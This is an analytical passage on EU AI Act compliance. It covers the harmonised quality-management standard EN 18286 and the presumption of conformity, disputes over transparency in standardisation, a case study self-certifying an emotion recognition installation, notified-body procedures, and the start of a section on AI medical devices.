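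EN 18286 seems not to have used this shortcut. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. A formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June, but Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, gives 12 July as the date of adoption. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, ratification follows the vote, so the June date may refer to the vote and the July date to ratification.

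EN 18286 began to give a presumption of conformity on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published a reference to it in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Approval of the standard alone had no legal effect under the Act. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es) reports that the Commission announced the publication on 19 October.

### What a provider has to do

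The draft that went out for enquiry, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), shows the structure of the standard, although the final version numbers its clauses differently. The draft defines quality as fulfilment of legal requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also counts customers' expectations. A bank's satisfaction with the credit model would therefore matter under ISO 9001 but not under the draft's definition.

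The provider's central document is a strategy for regulatory compliance. To write it, the provider determines which legal requirements apply and which of its AI systems the QMS covers, then chooses how to demonstrate compliance with each requirement in Articles 9 to 15. The draft in CEN's catalogue allows four approaches, alone or in combination: harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, the Commission's common specifications, other standards, and other technical solutions. Its example of the last is a maker of AI fall detectors that develops its own solution from an in-depth risk assessment. The software firm can't yet choose a cited standard or a common specification for the accuracy of its credit model, so it would have to justify another method.

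The table below follows the main groups of clauses in the draft. The last column gives examples of records an assessor might reasonably ask the credit-scoring firm to produce.

| Group of clauses | What the provider does | Records an assessor might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | Identifies legal requirements, sets the scope of the QMS and writes the compliance strategy | The strategy, with a method and reasons for each requirement |
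| Management responsibility | Adopts a quality policy and assigns roles and authority | The name of the person who can block a release, and any occasion when they did |
| Planning | Sets measurable quality objectives and deals with risks to the QMS itself | Objectives with figures and dates, and the results |
| Support | Provides resources, competent staff and communication | Qualifications of the people who tested the model |
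| Product realisation | Controls risks, design, data, verification, validation and product documentation | Thresholds dated before the tests, test reports, and the origin of the loan data |
| Operation and control | Manages suppliers, changes, monitoring after release, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements | A log of changes, with a decision on whether each required a new assessment |
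| Performance evaluation | Reviews and improves the QMS | Minutes of reviews, and evidence that corrections worked |

An assessor can learn more by following one event, such as the retraining of the model last March, through the records than by only checking that these documents exist. The records should show who asked for the change, which tests the new version passed, who approved it, and whether the firm updated the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If the records stop halfway, the firm probably doesn't follow its written change procedure.

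The draft distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that the provider has met specified requirements. Validation also involves checking whether those requirements are adequate for the system's intended purpose. If the firm has specified that its model must detect at least 75% of defaulters under 25, a test on past loans can verify that it does. To validate the model, the firm must also consider whether 75% is good enough for lending decisions. A firm that took validation seriously would have to address this question, which Article 15 leaves open, but it would have to find its own answer because under the draft the provider sets its own quality objectives.

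For risks to fundamental rights, the draft suggests several optional ways to verify that countermeasures work, including consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions, and having a team of independent experts review the system. The annex on how to consult people about fundamental rights is "informative", which in a standard means guidance that a provider may ignore. The credit-scoring firm might therefore be able to follow the standard without speaking to any rejected applicants, though its other evidence on discrimination would then have to be stronger.

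### Smaller firms and existing systems

Article 17(2) allows providers to implement the QMS in proportion to the size of their organisation, as long as they keep the rigour and level of protection the Act requires. CEN and CENELEC included the same principle in the draft's introduction. The original Act also allowed microenterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than ten staff) to meet some elements of the QMS in a simplified way, and required the Commission to issue guidelines on which elements.

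In a start-up of four people, one person might reasonably be responsible for data, incidents and contact with authorities. The firm could keep its change log in a spreadsheet and hold its management review informally, provided someone wrote down the decisions. A staff shortage would not justify leaving out the tests for young applicants. Separating the people who build a model from those who check it is harder in such a small firm, so it could sensibly pay an outsider for a day or two to examine the test results.

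A provider with a QMS under another law does not need a second one. Medical device manufacturers commonly follow ISO 13485, a quality standard for their industry, and the draft recommends adding the AI requirements to their existing processes.

### The presumption as an argument

The legal effect of the standard depends on a short argument:

1. The Official Journal has cited the standard.
2. The standard covers a particular requirement.
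3. The provider follows the standard.
4. Authorities must therefore presume that the provider meets that requirement.

The citation has been in place since 14 October 2026, but it may not be permanent. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard does not entirely satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission decides whether to maintain, restrict or withdraw the citation.

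A harmonised standard has an annex, usually called Annex ZA, with a table that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. In EN 18286, the table reportedly covers Article 17(1), which lists the elements a QMS must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1). It reportedly doesn't cover Article 17(2) to (4), which deal with proportionality, integration with systems under other laws, and banks. A start-up that shortens its procedures because it is small therefore gets no presumption that the shortened procedures are acceptable. A bank that relies on financial rules on internal governance, as Article 17(4) allows, must show compliance with those rules instead.

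The first sentence of Article 11(1) requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The second sentence, which the table does not include, requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. A provider can therefore use the standard to show that it has up-to-date documentation, but not that the documentation demonstrates the system's compliance.

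Risk management is treated similarly. Article 17(1) requires the QMS to include the risk management system described in Article 9. The credit-scoring firm can show that risk management is part of its procedures by following EN 18286. But because Article 9 is not in the table, the firm gets no presumption that it has found the right risks or reduced them to an acceptable level.

The law does not presume that a provider follows the standard. This is a question of fact, which the provider answers itself under internal control. An authority that doubts the answer can ask for the records. It would have good grounds for doubt if several incidents had occurred and nobody had used the procedure for reporting them. Even a provider that has followed every clause can lose the presumption of conformity if an authority shows that it does not meet the requirement.

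### Does the presumption reach Article 17?

The Act's wording does not clearly extend the presumption of conformity to Article 17. Article 40(1), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, gives the presumption to high-risk AI systems that conform to cited standards, and it applies to the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17 is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers, and concerns an organisation's procedures, not an AI system. The Commission's request of June 2025 likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

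Read literally, Article 40 therefore gives EN 18286 a presumption of conformity with only one sentence of Article 11. A provider that followed the standard would have good evidence that it met Article 17, but the authority would not have to presume that it did.

The Commission clearly takes a broader view. Its request included a standard on quality management. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said ISO/IEC 42001 could not give a presumption of conformity with Article 17 because of the standard's content, but it did not suggest that no standard could. A recital to the Act also describes harmonised standards as a means of demonstrating conformity with "the requirements of this Regulation", without limiting this to Section 2.

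The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards poses a similar difficulty. One criterion is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence", as any standard for Article 17 probably must. The Commission cited the standard anyway, so it presumably considers quality management an exception.

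The broader reading makes more sense of the Commission's request, although the literal reading is closer to the wording of Article 40. The difference may be small in practice, since an authority would find it awkward to penalise a firm for procedures that the Commission had reviewed and approved. The difference would matter in a court case in which neither side could prove whether the QMS was adequate, because the provider would win if the presumption applied but might lose otherwise. No court has yet decided the point.

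### Good procedures and bad models

Two firms could follow EN 18286 equally well and sell very different credit models. One might require its model to detect 75% of young defaulters and the other 60%. Both could record their reasons, fix the threshold before testing, test on suitable data and pass. Their QMS records might look almost the same, and an assessor who saw only those records could not tell which model was more accurate. A provider can also use one QMS for several AI systems, so an assessor may learn very little about any one of them from evidence about the QMS.

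Fairness is even harder to infer from procedures. The draft defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. For fundamental rights, it lists factors that affect severity, such as how many people are affected, whether any of them are children, and whether the harm is reversible. This helps a firm compare risks, but the definition of severity does not yield a numerical measure, so the firm must still decide how many wrongful refusals among young applicants are too many.

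A good QMS makes the other evidence more believable. A detection rate of 80% is more credible if dated records show that the firm set its threshold in advance, kept the test loans out of the training data and tested the version it now sells. Without such records, an assessor would have to consider that the firm might have run twenty tests and reported only the best. After release, a QMS should also help the firm notice when its model becomes less accurate. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging best practices in AI governance. EN 18286 fits that role well, as long as nobody treats good practice as a substitute for test results.

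Some of the publicity blurs this distinction. In June, CEN and CENELEC told consumers that the standard meant stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. That may prove true if better procedures lead to better models, but it depends on how providers behave, and the standard has not been in use long enough for anyone to check.

### The standards still missing

The standards that would cover the systems themselves in more detail, those on risk management, logging, accuracy and robustness, data, bias, cybersecurity and conformity assessment, were still in development on 21 October 2026, according to the timeline by European Parliament Research. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is one of the more advanced. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a Slovenian edition of it dated 1 July 2026, which suggests that the draft had reached public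 enquiry.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm, severity and fundamental rights from the risk management standard, prEN 18228, which was then still a working draft. If JTC 21 has since changed those definitions, providers may have to work with two standards that use the same words differently until JTC 21 revises one of them. However, the draft of EN 18286 has no "normative references" (other standards that a user must also follow), so providers can apply EN 18286 now without waiting for the other standards.

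CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the delayed standards available by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin. Skipping the formal vote would shorten the process, while a critical review by the Commission could lengthen it. The cybersecurity standard could well be ready in time, but a draft that enters its enquiry after 2026 probably won't be, unless its later stages go faster than those of EN 18286.

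For biometric systems, a delay in the standard can also affect whether a notified body must be involved. Firms that design their tests in early 2027 may have to revise them when the standards appear, or explain why their own methods are good enough.

### Common specifications as a fallback

The Act provides an alternative in case the standards fail to arrive or are inadequate. Under Article 41 the Commission may adopt common specifications itself if one of the following has happened:

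- no European standards organisation accepted its request
- the organisations missed the deadline
- the standards do not address fundamental rights sufficiently
- the standards do not comply with the request

Common specifications are also allowed only if the Official Journal has not cited a suitable standard and there is no prospect of it citing one within a reasonable period, so a missed deadline is not enough. While JTC 21 is still producing drafts, opponents of common specifications can argue that a standard is on its way.

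A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its solution is at least equivalent, whereas a provider that does not follow a harmonised standard only has to show that it meets the Act. If the Commission specified that credit models must detect at least 75% of defaulters in every age group, a firm with a lower threshold would have to justify that its solution was at least equivalent.

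The Commission replied to the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory. It preferred to support JTC 21 because, it said, standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society. It might also issue guidance to fill the gaps, which would be quicker to produce but gives no presumption of conformity.

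The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has argued that common specifications should play a larger role. It thinks JTC 21's standards focus on procedure and documentation, and it wants the Commission to address the safety and fundamental rights concerns they leave out. It also suggests that a benchmarking institute could take up questions that the committee avoids or answers inadequately. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that EU product law was originally designed to leave political decisions to EU institutions. Deciding how many creditworthy people a model may wrongly reject is at least partly political. The Commission would be more accountable for that decision than a committee of experts, although it has no obvious source of better answers.

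### Who writes the standards

The European Commission calls standardisation a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Consumer groups have long doubted that this is a good way to protect the public from AI. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) says the European system has produced more than 3,600 harmonised standards over three decades but is ill-equipped for newer challenges such as AI's risks to consumers.

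In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's part in the process, arguing that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It also wanted a better balance of interests on the committees. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September (Anjinho, 2025).

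The Commission replied that JTC 21 was more diverse than its critics supposed. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission had no official statistics, and the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform closed to outsiders. The "independents" may also include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted identified. Even an accurate count of members would not show who does most of the drafting, which takes time that a large company can spare more easily than a charity can.

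Civil society groups have some influence. Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions follow the work with EU funding, which totals about €4.2 million a year for standards on all subjects, including AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC, the consumer organisation, contributed to the standard from the beginning. The environmental organisation seems only to monitor the AI work. The Commission acknowledges that all four find the long process and its costs difficult.

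The complainant proposed using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups as a model. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude AI providers and deprive JTC 21 of their technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it is weak against a disclosure rule, which would still let an engineer from a large AI company take part as long as the public knew who employed them.

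The Commission also said that seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21 and that it reviews every finished standard before citing it. It does not consider itself entitled to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows EU law and matches the requirements. This limit would be hard to apply to a standard on accuracy, because the choice of metric and threshold is both technical content and the substance of the legal requirement.

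### Who can read them

CEN and CENELEC's national members sell the finished standards. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that harmonised standards are part of EU law. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free access to four of them. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021 (Johansen, *When the technical meets the political*). On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling and found an overriding public interest in disclosure (case C-588/21 P). The Commission has since acknowledged, in a decision on other standards, that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's rules on access to documents (European Commission, 2024).

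According to the Commission, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reasoning, anyone has been able to request EN 18286 since 14 October 2026, including a loan applicant who wants to know what procedures a provider should have followed. The ruling does not require CEN and CENELEC to publish the standard free online. They maintain that, subject to the judgment, only their own sales and copyright policy in principle governs copying and distribution.

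Drafts and minutes are harder to obtain. The Commission had already told Corporate Europe Observatory, in a reply that the European Ombudsman quoted, that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing JTC 21's minutes. It later added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, so it would have to refuse requests for them unless there was an overriding public interest. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court took no position on whether such an interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

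CEN and CENELEC defended their practice in an annex to the Commission's reply. Their rules keep working documents within the bodies that take part, but every draft goes to a public enquiry. For AI they had done more than usual, with a public website for JTC 21, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct forbids them to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. This confidentiality may help experts speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company argued for a weaker requirement that would suit its own product.

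The Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work before approving it. But Anjinho also made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. This request was the headline of a news item two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

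The Commission does not have to follow these suggestions, and the remaining standards may be finished before it changes anything. If it changes nothing, people will be able to read the accuracy standard once it is cited, but not the committee's discussions about whether to include a minimum level of accuracy.

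## An emotion recognition system and the choice between self-assessment and a notified body

A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show that its model is accurate and fair. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to produce such evidence for software that recognises emotions from faces. They rebuilt the system, improved it, and assessed the result themselves against a published catalogue of criteria. Emotion recognition belongs to the biometric group in Annex III, for which the AI Act allows self-assessment only under certain conditions that no provider can meet until the missing harmonised standards are available.

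### The installation and its model

RIOT is an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A visitor stands in front of the screen while a webcam records their face, and the story changes according to the emotion the software detects. The original software, an open-source program called EmoPy, had no active developers. When Autischer and colleagues assessed it in an earlier study, they could list its faults but not correct them. For the new study, they built a close copy, EmoTorch, and published the code.

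The copy, which served as the baseline, sorted faces into four categories: anger, fear, calm and surprise. It had about 1,700 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers used 20,940 images from two public collections, FER-2013 and Extended Cohn-Kanade. On the validation images, the model chose the correct label 53.88% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

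The assessment found several defects. The images came without information on race, gender or age, so nobody could check whether the model worked equally well for different groups. The researchers estimated these characteristics with FairFace, a program that infers them from a photograph. Its estimates showed that the faces were mostly white and middle-aged, though fairly balanced by gender. The training images also included no simulated head coverings, and the model gave very low confidence scores to its answers, even the correct ones.

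The researchers then replaced the model with one that had more than 300,000 parameters and changed the training method to give more weight to rarer emotions. They added a third image collection, halved the number of calm faces, and labelled each image by gender, race and age group. They also made altered copies of the images to imitate poor lighting, blur, hair across the face and head coverings.

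| Measure | Baseline model | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (uncertainty) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by gender | Not reported | 69.78% female, 66.22% male |
| Accuracy by race | Not reported | Nearly 70% Caucasian, 67% Asian, 62% African-American |
| Accuracy by age | Not reported | Above 68% up to age 69, 45.61% from age 70 |
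| Accuracy on blurred images | Not reported | 54.89% |

The new model is probably better, but we can't tell from the table by how much. The baseline figure comes from validation images in the old data, and the later figure from test images in the enlarged data, which had a different mix of emotions. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from easier images. The researchers also reported no subgroup results for the baseline, so there is no evidence that the model became fairer. They had both models and could have settled both questions by testing them on the same images.

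Autischer and colleagues concluded that the enhanced system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness, two of its six dimensions. They had rated other dimensions as medium risk too, but left them out for lack of time.

### How the catalogue works

The *AI Assessment Catalog* from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, is meant for both developers and outside assessors. Its six dimensions are fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The institute completed it before the AI Act was final.

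The assessor first determines the protection needs by estimating, for each dimension, how much harm a failure could cause in the particular application. If the harm would be slight, a short justification is enough. Otherwise the assessor analyses the risks and sets criteria, with numerical targets where possible. The developer documents the measures it has taken to meet these criteria, from the choice of data to how the system is operated. The assessor then explains, based on this evidence, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

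The last step also covers conflicts between dimensions. In the RIOT experiment, labelling faces by race made it possible to test for fairness but also created sensitive information about the people in the photographs. A data protection assessment would have had to consider this.

The result resembles an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers have long used such arguments for railways and nuclear plants, where a pile of test reports does not by itself explain why a design is safe enough. Autischer and colleagues do not present their results as an assurance case, but their finding on race fits the form:

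| Part of the case | Content in the RIOT experiment | Question for an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model works acceptably well for visitors of different races | What would a mistake cost the visitor? |
| Argument | The researchers compared accuracy between groups and considered the largest gap, 7.85 percentage points, acceptable | Why is a gap of this size acceptable? |
| Evidence | Test accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | How many faces were in each group, and how reliable are the race labels? |
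| Assumption | The test photographs resemble the faces that the webcam will record | Has anyone tested the model at the installation? |

The case is weakest in its argument, because the researchers measured a gap of 7.85 points but gave no limit against which to judge it. That gap could well be tolerable in an art installation, where a mistake may only send the film in an odd direction. It would be much harder to defend in a system that security staff used to pick out people for questioning.

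The age results are harder to accept, even for RIOT. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was more than 22 points lower than for younger groups, yet the paper describes the gaps in all tested categories as acceptable. The researchers said that they could find no more images of older people and that this group was not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be solved before certification for other uses. This in effect limits the claim to visitors under 70, which is legitimate if the instructions for use include that limit and the exhibitor can act on it.

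The paper's text does not give the number of older faces, but 26 correct answers out of 57 would produce the reported 45.61%. With a group that small, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 59%. Even the upper end is well below the result for younger people, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

### What running the model revealed

The catalogue relies mainly on documentation. Autischer and colleagues argue that documentation alone would not have revealed the baseline's most serious fault, its lack of confidence. The existing documentation reported accuracy and showed which emotions the model confused. The researchers found only by running the model that it gave its top answer a probability of about 27%, when an even split across the four categories would give 25%. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the four-category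 maximum of about 1.39.

This is a good argument for testing, although the finding may be less serious than the paper suggests. The baseline was trained with cosine proximity loss, which rewards the right proportions between the four outputs and ignores their size. Suppose the outputs are 0.1 for anger and 0 for the rest. Softmax, the usual formula for turning outputs into probabilities, then gives anger about 27%. Making all the outputs 50 times larger would raise this to about 98% without changing the label the model chooses for any face. If the researchers used softmax, the low confidence may reflect the scale of the outputs more than how dependable the answers were.

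The enhanced model, by contrast, may be overconfident. Its average confidence was 78.7% and its accuracy 68.19%, a gap of about 10 points if both figures cover the same images. Autischer and colleagues treat the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, but a calibration check like the one for the credit model would be a better test. Overconfidence would matter if, for example, RIOT ignored uncertain answers, because too many of them would get through.

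The documents were also more informative than the paper acknowledges. For the final assessment, the researchers set a minimum accuracy of 60%, without explaining the figure. The original documents gave the baseline's accuracy as about 54%, so a reader could have seen that it fell below this minimum without running the model. But those documents lacked the predefined threshold that Article 9 requires.

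None of these tests established that the model recognises emotions. They measured how often its output agreed with the labels on photographs, and those labels record how an expression looks, not necessarily what the person felt. A recital to the Act mentions serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition. A thorough assessor would have to determine what the system can justifiably be said to detect before considering its accuracy.

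### When a biometric provider needs a notified body

The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other uses are high-risk, and Autischer and colleagues place RIOT in this category. Anyone who wanted to put such a system into service after 2 December 2027 would have to choose a procedure under Article 43(1). The conditions, as the European Commission's *Article 43* page reproduces them, depend on standards and not on how dangerous the particular system is:

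| The provider's situation | Procedure |
|---|---|
| It has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications where these are the applicable rules | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications are available | Notified body |
| Harmonised standards exist, but the provider has applied only part of them or none | Notified body |
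| Only common specifications exist, and the provider has not applied them | Notified body |
| The Official Journal has cited a standard with a restriction | Notified body for the restricted part |

At present, the second row applies. A provider that follows EN 18286 has only a weak argument that it has "applied harmonised standards" and may therefore assess itself, because Article 43(1) refers to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 reportedly covers only one sentence of those. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's national accreditation body also read the article as requiring a notified body if standards are unavailable or the provider has not applied them fully (*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, 2026).

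The missing standards therefore affect providers differently. A firm with a credit-scoring model assesses itself whether or not standards exist. Without them, the provider of an interactive film would have to pay a notified body, although a wrong credit score can do far more harm than a wrongly chosen scene. The rule makes more sense for biometric systems in general, which include systems that identify people at a distance.

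The obligation to use a notified body may be temporary. Once standards for all the requirements have been cited in the Official Journal, a provider that applies them in full can choose internal control instead. If that happens before December 2027, some biometric providers may never need a notified body. This uncertainty makes it harder for assessors to judge whether investing in biometric expertise will pay.

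The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when a biometric system is to be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. The European Union also made the Commission responsible for assessing, before release, systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party assessment. These could include an emotion recognition product that a large AI company builds on its own general-purpose model.

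### The Annex VII procedure

With a notified body, the provider goes through two linked assessments, one of its quality management system and one of the technical documentation for the particular AI system. Jacobs and colleagues note that the procedure largely follows Module H1, an existing template in EU product law. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out these steps:

1. The provider applies for an assessment of its quality management system. It submits its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover, and the technical documentation for each.
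2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. The provider applies for an assessment of the technical documentation of the system it wants to release. In both applications it declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so it cannot try several at once and keep the most lenient.
4. The notified body examines the documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
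5. It may demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
6. As a last resort, it may ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. It must give reasons and must first have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.
7. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

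The fifth step addresses the weakness that Autischer and colleagues found in document-based assessments. A notified body that suspected the model's confidence was low could ask for the probabilities behind each answer, or run the model itself, without seeing its parameters. Anyone can download EmoTorch, so access would not be an obstacle. But the notified body would have to think of these checks itself, since Annex VII does not prescribe any particular test.

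Access to data on race could be more difficult. Article 4a allows providers to process such data to detect bias only if, among other conditions, no other party has access to them and the provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias. Annex VII gives the notified body full access to the test data. Article 4a makes no exception for notified bodies, though the legislature may not have meant "other parties" to include them. A provider that has already deleted the data on race could show its old results, but the notified body could not repeat the comparison.

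The certificate identifies the provider and the system, and states the conclusions and any conditions. Under Article 44, it is valid for at most four years for an Annex III system, and the notified body can extend it for further periods of up to four years after a reassessment. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose to the notified body, which decides whether they require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Replacing a 1,700-parameter model with one nearly 200 times larger would be a clear candidate for a new assessment.

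Surveillance continues while the system is on sale. The notified body periodically audits the quality management system, and it may visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems and retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no fixed interval for the audits, but a notified body could still notice over the years that a provider's tests were becoming less demanding. Under internal control, this is unlikely to come to light unless an authority asks for the file.

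### Accredited, but not yet notified

Only a notified body can issue this certificate. To become one, an assessor usually obtains accreditation, an official confirmation of its competence, and then applies to the notifying authority in its country. An applicant without accreditation can submit other evidence, according to the copy of Article 29 published by Springlex (2024). If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object, or two months if the assessor is not accredited.

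A notification covers only particular types of system. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for these types, including AIB 0203 for emotion recognition and AIH 0204 for machine learning on images and video. A body assessing RIOT would presumably need both codes. A body with experience only in voice analysis might therefore be competent to assess emotion recognition in a call centre's software but not in a film.

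Two companies have completed the accreditation stage for biometrics. On 10 March, the testing and certification company DEKRA (2026) announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later, the British standards and certification group BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three types of biometrics.

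DEKRA described itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems, which is easy to misread. The German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that accreditation confirms an assessor's competence, but only notified bodies may carry out third-party assessments under the AI Act. Neither company's announcement mentions a notification, so it is unclear whether any body had been designated under the Act by December 2026, and in which country. The definitive source is the public list of notified bodies, which must include each body's number and activities. The Commission is required to keep this list, according to its *Article 35* page.

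The rules on designating notified bodies already apply, but designation has been held up by the same national delays that contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate assessors of medical AI. The Bundesnetzagentur described a plan to use Germany's existing notification structures for product law unless the government or legislature decided otherwise. Biometric systems fit awkwardly into such a plan because many of them, including RIOT, are not covered by any older product law.

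Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects the necessary EU and national implementing acts perhaps in early 2027 and says designation can begin only after that. Team-NB focuses on medical AI, and notified bodies for biometric systems may be ready sooner. An interim arrangement lets existing notified bodies assess AI in the products they already cover, but it does not apply to biometric systems under Annex III.

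Assessors also lack detailed guidance on how to carry out assessments. An EU document on IPEX, a platform for exchange between parliaments, lists planned guidelines, including some on the competence and designation of assessors. The German technology association VDE says a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, will set out the types of evidence required for each of the Act's requirements and help notified bodies assess systems consistently. Until the standard is available, two notified bodies could reasonably disagree about whether 68% accuracy is appropriate for an interactive film.

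### How far a catalogue can prepare a provider

Autischer and colleagues consider the catalogue valuable preparation for compliance. They do not consider it a substitute, because harmonised standards are incomplete, so a provider cannot rely on a presumption of conformity, and because an assessment with the catalogue is not the procedure the Act requires.

The conclusion is right, but the first reason needs qualification. A provider can comply without harmonised standards, but for a biometric system it then needs a notified body. The paper does not discuss notified bodies, so it omits the most important practical difference between its self-certification and a legal assessment of the same system. Even with a perfect score in all six dimensions, the provider could not sign its own declaration without that outside assessment.

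The evidence that the catalogue helps is encouraging but limited. The strongest evidence is the demographic labelling, because the fairness criteria required information that the original developers had never collected. A competent developer might have made the other improvements, the larger network and the better training method, without the catalogue. The study had no comparison group of developers working without it, and the people who improved the model also decided that it passed. The researchers also report that they produced documentation naturally as they worked, which is plausible and would save a provider from reconstructing its decisions later.

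A notified body could use much of this material, including the description of the data, the subgroup results and the tests with altered images. It would still need evidence on human oversight, logging, cybersecurity and instructions for use, and evidence that the provider has a working quality management system. Assessing the catalogue's other four dimensions would fill some of these gaps.

Providers can buy an outside opinion before a notified body is available. Singal (2026) reports in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* that BSI introduced a scheme covering high-risk biometrics in October. The German testing company TÜV SÜD offers a certificate for AI products, but according to its announcement on PresseBox, the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to affix the CE marking. Know Center, the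 Austrian research centre where Waxnegger and Kowald work, has its own voluntary seal. The criteria in its *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline* (2026) include economic viability and "digital humanism", which Articles 9 to 15 do not require.

Such services are most useful if the provider can reuse the evidence in the legal assessment. For a system like RIOT, the provider would need to set the accuracy threshold and the largest acceptable gap between groups before testing, record the reasons for both, and run the old and new models on the same images. It would also need to test the system on real visitors in front of the webcam, including some over 70.

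## AI medical devices assessed by notified bodies

Notified bodies have examined AI software in medical devices for years under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745). This gives them much more experience than they have with emotion recognition, where they will have almost no earlier cases to go by when they assess systems under the AI Act. For example, a manufacturer of software that flags suspected disease on chest X-rays and moves urgent images to the top of the radiologist's list already has to convince an outside assessor that the software is safe and works. From 2 August 2028, new devices of this kind will also have to meet Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and one assessment will cover both laws.

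### From device class to high-risk status

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed collapsed lung can be fatal, but official guidance also considers how much the output determines the decision. Software that reorders images for a radiologist will therefore usually be in a lower class than software that makes the diagnosis alone. Both need assessment by a notified body, as do all devices above class I.

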